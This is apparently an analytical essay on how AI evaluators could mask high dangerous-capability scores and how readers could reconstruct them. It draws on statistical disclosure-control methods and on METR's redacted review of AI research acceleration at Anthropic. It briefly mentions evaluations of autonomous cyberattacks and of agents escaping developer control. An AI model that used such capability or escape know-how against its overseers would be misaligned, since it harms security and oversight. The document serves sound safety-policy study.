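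Frequent updates give readers more chances to work out a masked score by subtracting one published average from the next. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that SecureBio now runs regularly on many models to see which they refuse. Most models' scores hardly moved between early October and early November, but Grok 4.7's refusal rate for hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio publishes each model's score separately. If it had published only a mean for Grok and four models whose scores stayed the same, the mean would have fallen by about 1.7 points. Readers could have multiplied that by five to get the size of Grok's drop, though they would still have had to find out which model had changed.

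Subtraction also works within a single release. If the publisher withholds the group mean but gives the average of all ten models, 46%, readers can multiply it by ten to get 460 and subtract the seven visible scores, which add up to 220. That leaves 240 for the three hidden models, an average of 80%.

Statistical agencies also face this problem. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting tables of business statistics, gives the example of a sector with three subsectors, where anyone can find a hidden subsector's production by subtracting the other two from the sector total. Agencies prevent this by hiding another figure that would have been safe to publish, a method called secondary suppression. An AI evaluator could also hide the 52% score, or drop the overall average, but the purpose of using group means was to preserve that average.

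### What a developer learns from its own score

Now suppose an independent institute publishes the table and three different companies made the hidden models. In quarter 9, the group contains two models with a mean score of 72%. Each of the two companies can double the mean, subtract its own score and learn its competitor's exact score.

With three models, the company whose model scored 78% knows only that the other two scores add up to 162. If it and one of the other companies shared their scores with each other, they could calculate the third company's score. A company that made two of the three models could calculate the remaining score on its own.

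For this reason, sdcTools advises agencies to combine the figures of businesses with the same owner before checking whether a group is large enough. This advice would matter for AI because leading developers release several strong models a year. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three models, all made by OpenAI. If the two Astra models and one model from another company had scored above a cut-off, OpenAI could have used the group mean to calculate the other company's result. A minimum of three should therefore apply to developers rather than models, and there may not be three developers with models above a high cut-off.

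Scores that developers publish themselves further reduce the number of unknown scores in a group. sdcTools gives the example of 100 companies, 99 of which are on the stock market and have to publish their figures. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the last company's figure. In a group of three models, the third model's score could be worked out the same way if two system cards gave exact scores for the same test.

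### How agencies decide that a group is unsafe

Agencies use several tests to decide whether a total or mean reveals too much. In these tests, X is the group's total and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are its values, from largest to smallest.

The simplest test is the minimum count, which the Census Bureau also applied to its group means. A group is unsafe if it has fewer than a set number of members, usually three. Agencies disagree about whether to require more. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, finds no threshold that is clearly right, since a higher one reduces the risk but makes the results less useful.

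Under the dominance rule, a group is unsafe if its n largest values make up more than k per cent of the total. It covers cases where one company accounts for nearly all of a sector's turnover, so the published total is close to that company's own turnover.

The p-percent rule deals with a company that subtracts its own figure to estimate a competitor's. A group is unsafe if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

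The second-largest company can subtract its own value from the total to estimate the largest value, as X − x₂. This estimate is too high by the amount the smaller companies contribute, and the p% rule requires that error to be at least p per cent of the largest value. sdcTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. Neither dominates the total, so a dominance rule based only on the largest value would pass the group. But the second company can estimate the first company's value as 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

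The group of three invented models passes all three tests.

| Test | The group is unsafe if | Result for 66, 78 and 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of 3 | It has fewer than three members | Three members, so it passes |
| Dominance, with n = 2 and k = 90 | The two largest scores exceed 90% of the total | They make up 72.5%, so it passes |
| p-percent, with p = 10 | The remaining score is less than 10% of the largest | 66 is 69% of 96, so it passes |

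Yet the company that scored 78% can work out that the top score is between 81% and 100%. The other two scores add up to 162, so the higher one must be at least half of that, and no score can exceed 100%. The company that scored 66% can narrow the range to 87% to 100%, because the other two scores add up to 174.

The p-percent rule misses this because it assumes only that values can't be negative. On that assumption, the company that scored 78% could work out only that the top score was at most 162, which is 69% too high. The cut-off lowers this limit to 102, which is 6% too high, so the group would fail a 10% test that took the cut-off into account. Agencies have a version of the rule for readers with prior knowledge. It assumes that the company with the second-highest score can already estimate the smaller values to within q per cent. With p at 10, the group fails if that company can estimate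 the lowest score to within about 14%.

Readers with no score of their own learn less, but they can still tell that the top score is at least 80%, because the highest score in a group can't be lower than the mean. Readers can infer more as the mean approaches 100%. If three scores average 95%, none can be below 85%, and if they average 100%, all three must be 100%. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on AISI's cyber range, so top-coding their success rates would have replaced two scores of 100% with a mean of 100%.

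Releasing additional statistics can remove the protection completely. Publishing the group's variance along with its mean would improve estimates of harm, but it would also let any reader work out that the top score is between about 89% and 97%. The company that scored 78% could calculate both other scores exactly, because it could use the mean and variance to find their sum and the sum of their squares.

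sdcTools stresses that agencies must keep the values of k and p secret. Otherwise, anyone who sees that a group has passed can rule out the scores that would have made it fail. This would be awkward for an AI evaluator, whose readers would want to know how it decided what to hide.

### Measuring the model again

If the test is public, readers can find a masked score by running the test themselves. The WMDP benchmark, for example, has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes software that runs it on open-weight models. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The score therefore measures what a model knows even if its safeguards are on. With that many questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of only about 0.6 points, though differences in prompts could add more.

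Readers can't rerun a test themselves if its questions are private, and the public version of a closed model may refuse many questions that evaluators put to a version without safeguards. But a report may contain enough other figures to correct for refusals. Suppose it masks the unsafeguarded model's score of 80% but gives two figures for the public version, which refuses half of the questions and answers 40% of the full set correctly. The public version is then right on 80% of the questions it answers, which matches the masked score if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest.

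In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards, since either set alone can mislead. A developer that did this and also top-coded its results would have to check that readers couldn't use one set to calculate the masked scores in the other.

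Other evaluators may also have tested the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model's average success rate on complete simulated attacks was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

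If AISI had masked its result for GPT-6 Astra, readers of Irregular's report would still have known that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor. They probably wouldn't have guessed that it would solve AISI's hardest range every time. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute itself had thought the range would last much longer. Results from a different test can show which model is stronger without revealing its exact score on the masked test, but an attacker may need only the ranking.

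### Predicting a score from general ability

A reader with no results from a similar test could try to predict the hidden score from general benchmarks, which developers publish for almost every model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method for a different purpose. Because uplift trials can take months, it suggests fitting a regression, a formula that predicts a trial's result from the model's public benchmark scores. Evaluators could then estimate the result for each minor new version and run trials only for spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. An outsider with enough past results could use the same kind of formula to estimate a masked score.

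The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a model's programming scores should give some indication of how well it can hack.

How accurately a hidden score can be predicted depends on the correlation. With a straight-line prediction, a correlation of r reduces the typical error to √(1 − r²) of what it would be without the prediction, so a correlation of 1 removes the error and a correlation of 0 leaves it unchanged. The three hidden scores in the invented table have a standard deviation of about 12 points. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the typical error to about 7 points, but 0.5 would reduce it only to about 11.

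Published correlations between safety tests and general ability vary widely. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of whether AI agents behave safely. One measure of accuracy correlated at 0.66 to 0.82 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Another measure, which counts only how often a model correctly recognises that a case is safe, correlated at 0.04 to 0.32. This second correlation was 0.85 when the study covered nine models and fell to 0.16 with 20, so a reader who built a formula from the first nine would have been far too confident in it. The safety tests also predicted each other poorly, with a median correlation of 0.22.

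*PropensityBench* (2025), which studies how readily models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a popular measure of general ability. *FUSE* (2026) ranked 12 models on knowledge, on defence against harmful requests, and on harm. The correlations between the three rankings were between 0.33 and 0.56, but with so few models, none was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

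Most of these studies measured how models behave, while a masked score would usually measure what a model can do. Developers can train a very capable model to refuse harmful requests, so general ability should predict behaviour less well than it predicts dangerous skills. But scores in closely related subjects can also move in different directions. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology but lower on molecular biology and on highly specialised biological knowledge.

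Sudden jumps are especially hard to predict. In 2026 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models in cyber ability by less than they had in 2025. It warned that this didn't show whether they would match the recent jumps by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Top-coding would therefore be most effective at hiding unexpectedly high scores, which are also the ones defenders would most need to know.

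### How much is already public by name

Masking one publisher's results would matter less if others kept releasing similar results with the models' names, as several already do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 named models and covers 17 benchmarks. The company says it publishes every result, but it keeps the test questions private.

Gray Swan mostly measures safeguards and behaviour, so its tracker wouldn't reveal a hidden capability score. But it gives information that may be more useful to an attacker. For 54 models, anyone can look up the chance that a single attempt will get past the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Visitors can also download the data behind the charts.

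SecureBio publishes capability scores too. Its public dashboard has current benchmark results, and a chart in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra plots models' virology scores by release date, from late 2023 to late 2026. The versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested scored between about 59% and 62%, close to the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If OpenAI had top-coded its own virology results, readers could have found a very similar figure in SecureBio's chart.

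AISI published solve times and costs as well as success rates for its hardest cyber range. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve it, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra, which completed 11 runs, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Top-coding the success rates would not have hidden these differences, which would probably matter to an attacker with a limited budget. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user couldn't expect the same results.

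AISI has also published results for named models on an easier range, a simulated attack with 32 steps. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI's graph shows each model's average and its best and worst runs, so readers can see the highest values, which top-coding would remove.

### What the label itself reveals

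Even if nobody could work out a model's exact score, readers who saw "above the cut-off" beside its name would know that it is among the most capable. In a survey, the same label reveals little about anyone, because readers don't know whose record it is.

The ten invented models give a rough idea of how much the label would help an attacker. An attacker who picked at random from all ten would complete the four-stage attack 16% of the time on average. This rises to 47% for a random pick from the three labelled "above 60", and to 85% for the model with the highest exact score. The label alone therefore provides almost half of the improvement that exact scores would. It would help real attackers less, because most would already favour recent models.

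OpenAI gave a similar signal before it released Astra by naming the model and saying that, after preliminary tests, it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Readers could conclude without a score that Astra was unusually capable at hacking. News coverage spreads such labels further. SecurityWeek reported that the classification required additional safeguards before release and described how Astra had discovered two previously unknown security flaws.

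The same signal is useful to governments and defenders. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report at least whether each model has crossed specific thresholds, as Anthropic did for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. If security concerns prevent a developer from publishing more, they want it to give the details to government bodies. They object to vague public results because policymakers can't use them to set rules or check companies' safety claims.

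A publisher could remove the signal by leaving out the models' names. Bowen and colleagues note that AISI did this in 2024, when it published anonymised findings on the cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities of four leading models. Gray Swan keeps models anonymous while people compete to break their safeguards, then names the models that were hardest and easiest to break.

Permanent anonymity would stop the public from comparing developers or holding them to account. Readers might learn that one of four models was dangerously capable, but not who had made it or whether its developer had protected it well. Bowen and colleagues could criticise Meta for giving only one vague sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they knew which model the sentence described. Researchers also could not link an anonymous model's dangerous-capability score to its results on other tests,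 which they would need to do to build the forecasts that Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

Masked model names can also be easy to guess because so few companies make leading models. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, days before OpenAI released it. If AISI had called it "Model A" but still published the test dates, most readers who follow AI would have known which model it was.

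## What readers lost when real results were withheld or hit a ceiling

When readers can't work out a missing result, they have to estimate risk without it. The effect on their estimates becomes clear only when someone compares the public results with the full ones, as Larrimore and colleagues did for incomes. METR made such a comparison in 2026, after Anthropic let it examine internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

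Developers treat the automation of AI research as a dangerous capability because progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a capability threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic considers the threshold met under two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

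### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, and that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version that was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR read this version and used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

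Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, but it would also have been consistent with a speed-up of 1.3. The pace would have to rise by more than half to reach the threshold of two from 1.3, but by less than 2% from 1.97. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A reader who shared that view could have learned little from the public wording about how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

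METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Most people who read "not yet" would have assumed they had not crossed it.

Anthropic's phrase "less than 2" resembles a top-coded score because it replaces a number with a range, but the range is open at the bottom rather than the top. Readers who see "above 60" can't tell how far a model has gone past the cut-off, but they at least know the score is high. "Less than 2" sounds reassuring, even though readers can't tell from it how close the company is to its threshold. Top-coding with a cut-off at 2 would have been more informative, because 1.97 is below the cut-off and Anthropic would have published it unchanged.

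### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to run its own tests on them.

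The team published its conclusions on November 5. Most members judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is a composite score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks, so harder tests can still distinguish models when easier ones no longer can. The table gives METR's estimates of how fast AECI has risen since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate.

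| Analysis | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may reflect earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

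METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. On that estimate, if the pace of progress had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's August statement was about the speed-up due to AI, but its threshold compares overall progress with the old rate and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed even if it had crossed the threshold.

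Cotra concluded from METR's published report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had said in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's uncertainty is too large to settle the disagreement, but with a figure of "about two, give or take a lot", the public would have known in August that the question was open to dispute.

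### The models missing from the trend

Until November, outsiders mostly had to judge Anthropic's pace from its released models. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at those models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. The scores of newer internal models made that hard to believe. They also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

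The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval. The difference between a single jump and a lasting acceleration matters more, because the two lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year and then rises by 19 points in one year. If 9 of those points came from a single jump, the index should gain another 20 points over the next two years. If the underlying rate has risen to 19, the index should gain 38. The first year's data are the same in both cases, so readers need results from the newest models to tell which forecast to believe.

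The public record was truncated because it left out the newest models entirely. A top-coded table would have shown readers how many internal models scored above the cut-off and, if it included dates, when Anthropic had finished them. But if the table had reported a single group mean for those models, it would still have flattened the trend above the cut-off, which was the part readers needed.

People disagree about how much of this the public could have known anyway. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's findings and thinks others should not have been, since Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had recently estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. But Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR specializes in measuring AI capabilities, so if it was misled by the public record, most officials and journalists probably were too.

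The gap will reopen as Anthropic trains new models. Kinniment and colleagues used public models when they updated METR's capability measurements later in November. To put unreleased models on the same timeline, METR had needed to know when each became available to most Anthropic employees, and outsiders do not normally get those dates.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative for those conclusions. The report includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss, although some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what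 Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason concerns competitors and does not mention criminals or terrorists. It is partly a safety argument, since a company that opposes an AI race has some reason not to help its rivals go faster, but any company would give the same reason for protecting its trade secrets.

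Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

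Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR's own description supports this only weakly, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. An outsider therefore can't tell whether to adjust the published estimate up or down. Readers of a plainly top-coded table know to adjust up, because its averages always err on the low side.

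Anthropic also removed different material from what top-coding would remove. It kept the verdict and a headline estimate but took out much of the reasoning and data that connected them. Releasing a group mean would not have fixed this, because most of the missing material was not a set of comparable scores that could be averaged.

Anthropic has not treated all of METR's work this way. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. The review was lighter and drew only on the internal version of the Risk Report, so there was less to redact. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted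 nothing important to its conclusions. That report was about the risk of AI agents escaping a developer's control. Details of how a company trains its models faster are worth more to a competitor, which may explain why Anthropic was much stricter in November.

### When the test itself sets the limit

A test can fail to measure high ability even when nobody withholds results. Once a model solves nearly every task, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability, and stronger models score about the same. Evaluators call such a test saturated.

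To a reader, a saturated test looks the same as top-coding with the cut-off at 100%. The difference is that a publisher that top-codes a score knows the true value, and could release it later, include it in a group mean or show it to a government. When a test is saturated, even the developer's own safety staff don't know the true value, and the only remedy is a harder test.

The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. Readers who saw only the rating would not have known that the company had become less confident in it.

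A developer whose tests no longer separate its models has to rely more on other evidence, such as staff surveys. Anthropic had already done so in its February report, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the staff survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

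In the autumn, METR met the same kind of evidence in informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack, where Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Outsiders can't repeat a survey of a company's employees the way they can rerun a public benchmark, so as tests saturate, the public depends more on evidence that only the developer can provide. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* illustrates this. Anthropic had requested no redactions in the February report that it wanted METR to comment on, but much of the report's case rested on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public could not see.

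### Biological tests, from 2025 to late 2026

Biology benchmarks hit a ceiling early. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed them for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, a step it called "precautionary and provisional". They found that publicly described benchmarks were common but saturated rapidly, and that it was unclear what high scores implied about the risk of biological weapons. The existing evaluations also did not fully answer the people who most doubted that language models add to that risk. Exact scores could not fill this gap, because a sceptic and a worried official could agree that a model had scored 95% and still disagree about whether it could help anyone make a pathogen.

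The Virology Capabilities Test has stayed useful longer than most. SecureBio's score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra is well below 100%, so the test can still show which of two models knows more. However, that score is almost three times that of the human experts, who were the main guide to what a score meant. A rise from 20% to 25% takes a model past the experts, but there is no similar reference point between 50% and 61%, so it is hard to say how much extra danger those 11 points represent. A test can become less useful for estimating risk long before any model reaches its maximum score.

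In cybersecurity, models have reached the maximum score on some tests, including ExploitBench and AISI's hardest range. AISI could still distinguish the two Astra models by the time and money they needed. This suggests that when success rates no longer distinguish models, evaluators can partly make up for it by reporting the time and money each success took, which may be more useful to defenders than perfect scores.

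### Task lengths beyond the longest tasks

METR can measure a long time horizon well only if it has tasks long enough to be difficult. Suppose its longest tasks take a person 16 hours. Under the formula given earlier, with β equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve half of them, a model with a 64-hour horizon would solve 80%, and a model with a 160-hour horizon would solve 91%.

If there are only ten such tasks, the last two models should differ by about one success, which could easily be luck. If a model solves all ten, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that its horizon is at least about 46 hours. The results would give no upper limit. The 46-hour figure assumes that the success curve keeps the same shape for tasks longer than any in the test.

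METR was already near this point in March with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon depended heavily on the choice of curve. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues indicates that the problem has grown since. This makes risk harder to estimate, because the uncertainty is greatest for the models that matter most.

A composite index such as AECI avoids the ceiling of any single test by adding harder ones. Its results then depend on an assumption about how much harder those tests are, which largely explains the wide range in METR's estimates, from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of this range would have remained even if Anthropic had published every benchmark score it had. The public was left uncertain about the pace of progress both because Anthropic chose to redact results and because the tests themselves were limited.

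### Who gains from the missing results

A company that decides which results to hide may benefit from hiding them. If a model scores high, the company may have to add expensive safeguards, delay a release or answer questions from regulators. A high score can also attract customers and investors, so it isn't obvious whether the company gains more by hiding the score or publishing it.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had reasons both to play up and to play down its progress. The company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Evidence of rapid progress might have pleased investors. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down, so proof that the company was speeding up would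 have been embarrassing.

Some of the evidence counts against the idea that Anthropic hid results to look safer. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which was less flattering than Anthropic's own public statement. In the August Risk Report, it revealed that one of its safeguards had contained a gap that went unnoticed there for eleven months, and it made its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk less favourable as a result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered the report moderately good news on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't test that assumption, because a company's admissions don't show what it has left out.

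Smaller choices in Anthropic's reporting have tended to be reassuring. "Less than two" sounded safer than "roughly two", and counting a missing survey answer as a "no" made the model look less capable. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives two earlier examples. Anthropic warned in its Claude Sonnet 3.7 report that a biology test had saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, but it did not repeat the warning for the Claude 4 models. Sonnet 3.7 had also passed two of three simulated network attacks, but Anthropic said only that Claude Opus 4 had "achieved generally higher performance" on all three.

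That last phrase is close to informal top-coding, because it replaced a high result with a statement that the result was higher than a known one. It hid little, since Stein-Perlman could infer that Opus 4 must have done very well. These examples suggest that when a developer has several defensible ways to describe a result, the public may get a less alarming one, though none of them proves that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

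Stein-Perlman complained mainly about missing explanations. OpenAI published results from four biological tests of its o3 model. It described one as "reaching saturation", and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only on the verge of helping novices create known biological threats, without saying what result would have changed this conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. In both cases, readers had exact numbers but couldn't check the company's conclusion.

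One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that current tests require little long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of limited use in a real attack. This may be right, but a developer that believes it could say so and name the test result that would worry it. Stein-Perlman was also unsure whether the tests mattered much, and doubted that their results had much effect on what companies released or how they protected it.

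Developers can also lower a score before deciding how to publish it. Stein-Perlman describes cyber tests where Meta got very low scores because its elicitation was poor. When other researchers repeated one set with better methods, the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 after recalculating to allow the model several attempts. A cut-off of 50% would have left both original scores visible, and readers would have taken them as exact.

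## Other ways to publish results while withholding dangerous detail

### Score bands

The simplest alternative to a group mean is to publish high scores in bands. For the ten invented models, a publisher could give exact scores up to 60% and, above that, use bands of 60 to 75, 75 to 90 and 90 to 100. The three highest scores, 66, 78 and 96, fall in different bands. A reader who uses the midpoint of each band would estimate these scores as 67.5, 82.5 and 95, and the overall mean as 46.5 instead of the true 46.

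The small error is partly luck. Depending on where the scores lie within their bands, the mean could be anywhere from 44.5 to 48.5, while a group mean would give exactly 46. But bands keep much of the information that averaging removes. Readers can see that the newest model is in the top band and that each of the last three models scored higher than the one before. A line fitted to the midpoints rises by 9.0 points per quarter, close to the true 8.8. If harm is the fourth power of the score, the midpoints overestimate the average harm of the top three models by about 5%, while the group mean underestimates it by 13%.

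Bands are less reliable for showing changes in the pace of progress. The last three true scores rose by 14, 12 and 18 points, but the band midpoints rose by 15.5, 15 and 12.5, so progress would seem to be slowing when it had just sped up.

A publisher can report a band for a single model on the day of its release, without waiting for a group of three. Later releases don't change a model's band, so readers can't work out its score by subtracting one table from the next. A company also can't use its own score to learn more about its competitors' scores than their bands show.

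However, bands do little to prevent misuse. An attacker looking for the strongest model would choose the one in the top band, the same model they would choose if they had exact scores. They would only know less precisely how reliable it is. Under the four-stage assumption, it would complete an attack between 66% and 100% of the time.

The top band also becomes crowded as models improve. A model that scores 99% fails a tenth as often as one that scores 90%, but both would be in the same band. The publisher could add narrower bands near 100%, as long as it chose the boundaries before running the tests. Otherwise it could set a boundary just above a model's score to keep that model in a lower band.

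### Counts above fixed thresholds

A publisher could also leave out the names of the strongest models and report how many reached each of several capability thresholds. With thresholds at 60, 70 and 90, the counts for the invented models are three, two and one. Because the counts are exact, they suit risk estimates that change in steps. In the earlier example, experts estimated a different chance of a successful attack for scores below 70, between 70 and 90, and above 90. The counts give the correct average for the top three models, about 18%, while the group mean gave 10%.

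These counts are bands with the model names removed, and readers can work out from them that the overall mean is between 44 and 48. Omitting the names gives little protection if a developer updates the counts with each release, because readers can see which model raised them. Omitting names would work better for a government institute that tested models from many companies and reported once or twice a year.

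The publisher needs to set the thresholds in advance, since a developer that has seen the results can choose one its model hasn't reached. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before or after the test. In their example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence for that skill and would warrant more tests.

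### The group mean with its variance

Releasing the variance along with the group mean improves estimates of harm, but in a small group it reveals too much about individual scores. If a group contains only two models, which scored 78% and 96%, the published mean is 87 and the variance is 81. The standard deviation is therefore 9, so readers can work out that the scores are 87 − 9 and 87 + 9. They would only have to guess which model had which score, and most would guess that the newer one did better.

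In a group of n scores with mean m and standard deviation s, the highest score must lie between

m + s / √(n − 1) and m + s × √(n − 1).

With two scores, the lower and upper limits on the highest score are both m + s. With the three invented scores, the limits are 89 and 97, as mentioned earlier. If ten scores had the same mean and standard deviation, the highest could be anywhere from 84 to 100. The variance is therefore safest to release for large groups, which are rare among leading AI models.

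### Random noise

Another option is to add a random number to the result before publishing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise this takes. Let M(D) be the noisy result calculated from a dataset D. The method meets the standard with privacy parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

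When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so any published result is at most 2.7 times as likely if a model scored 96% as if it scored 61%. Readers can therefore learn little about any single score from the result. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that changing one record could change the result. If three scores all lie between 60 and 100, changing one of them can move their mean by up to 13.3 points. With ε at 1, the standard deviation is then about 19 points, nearly half the 40-point range. Noise that large would push a true mean of 80 below 60 or above 100 about 22% of the time.

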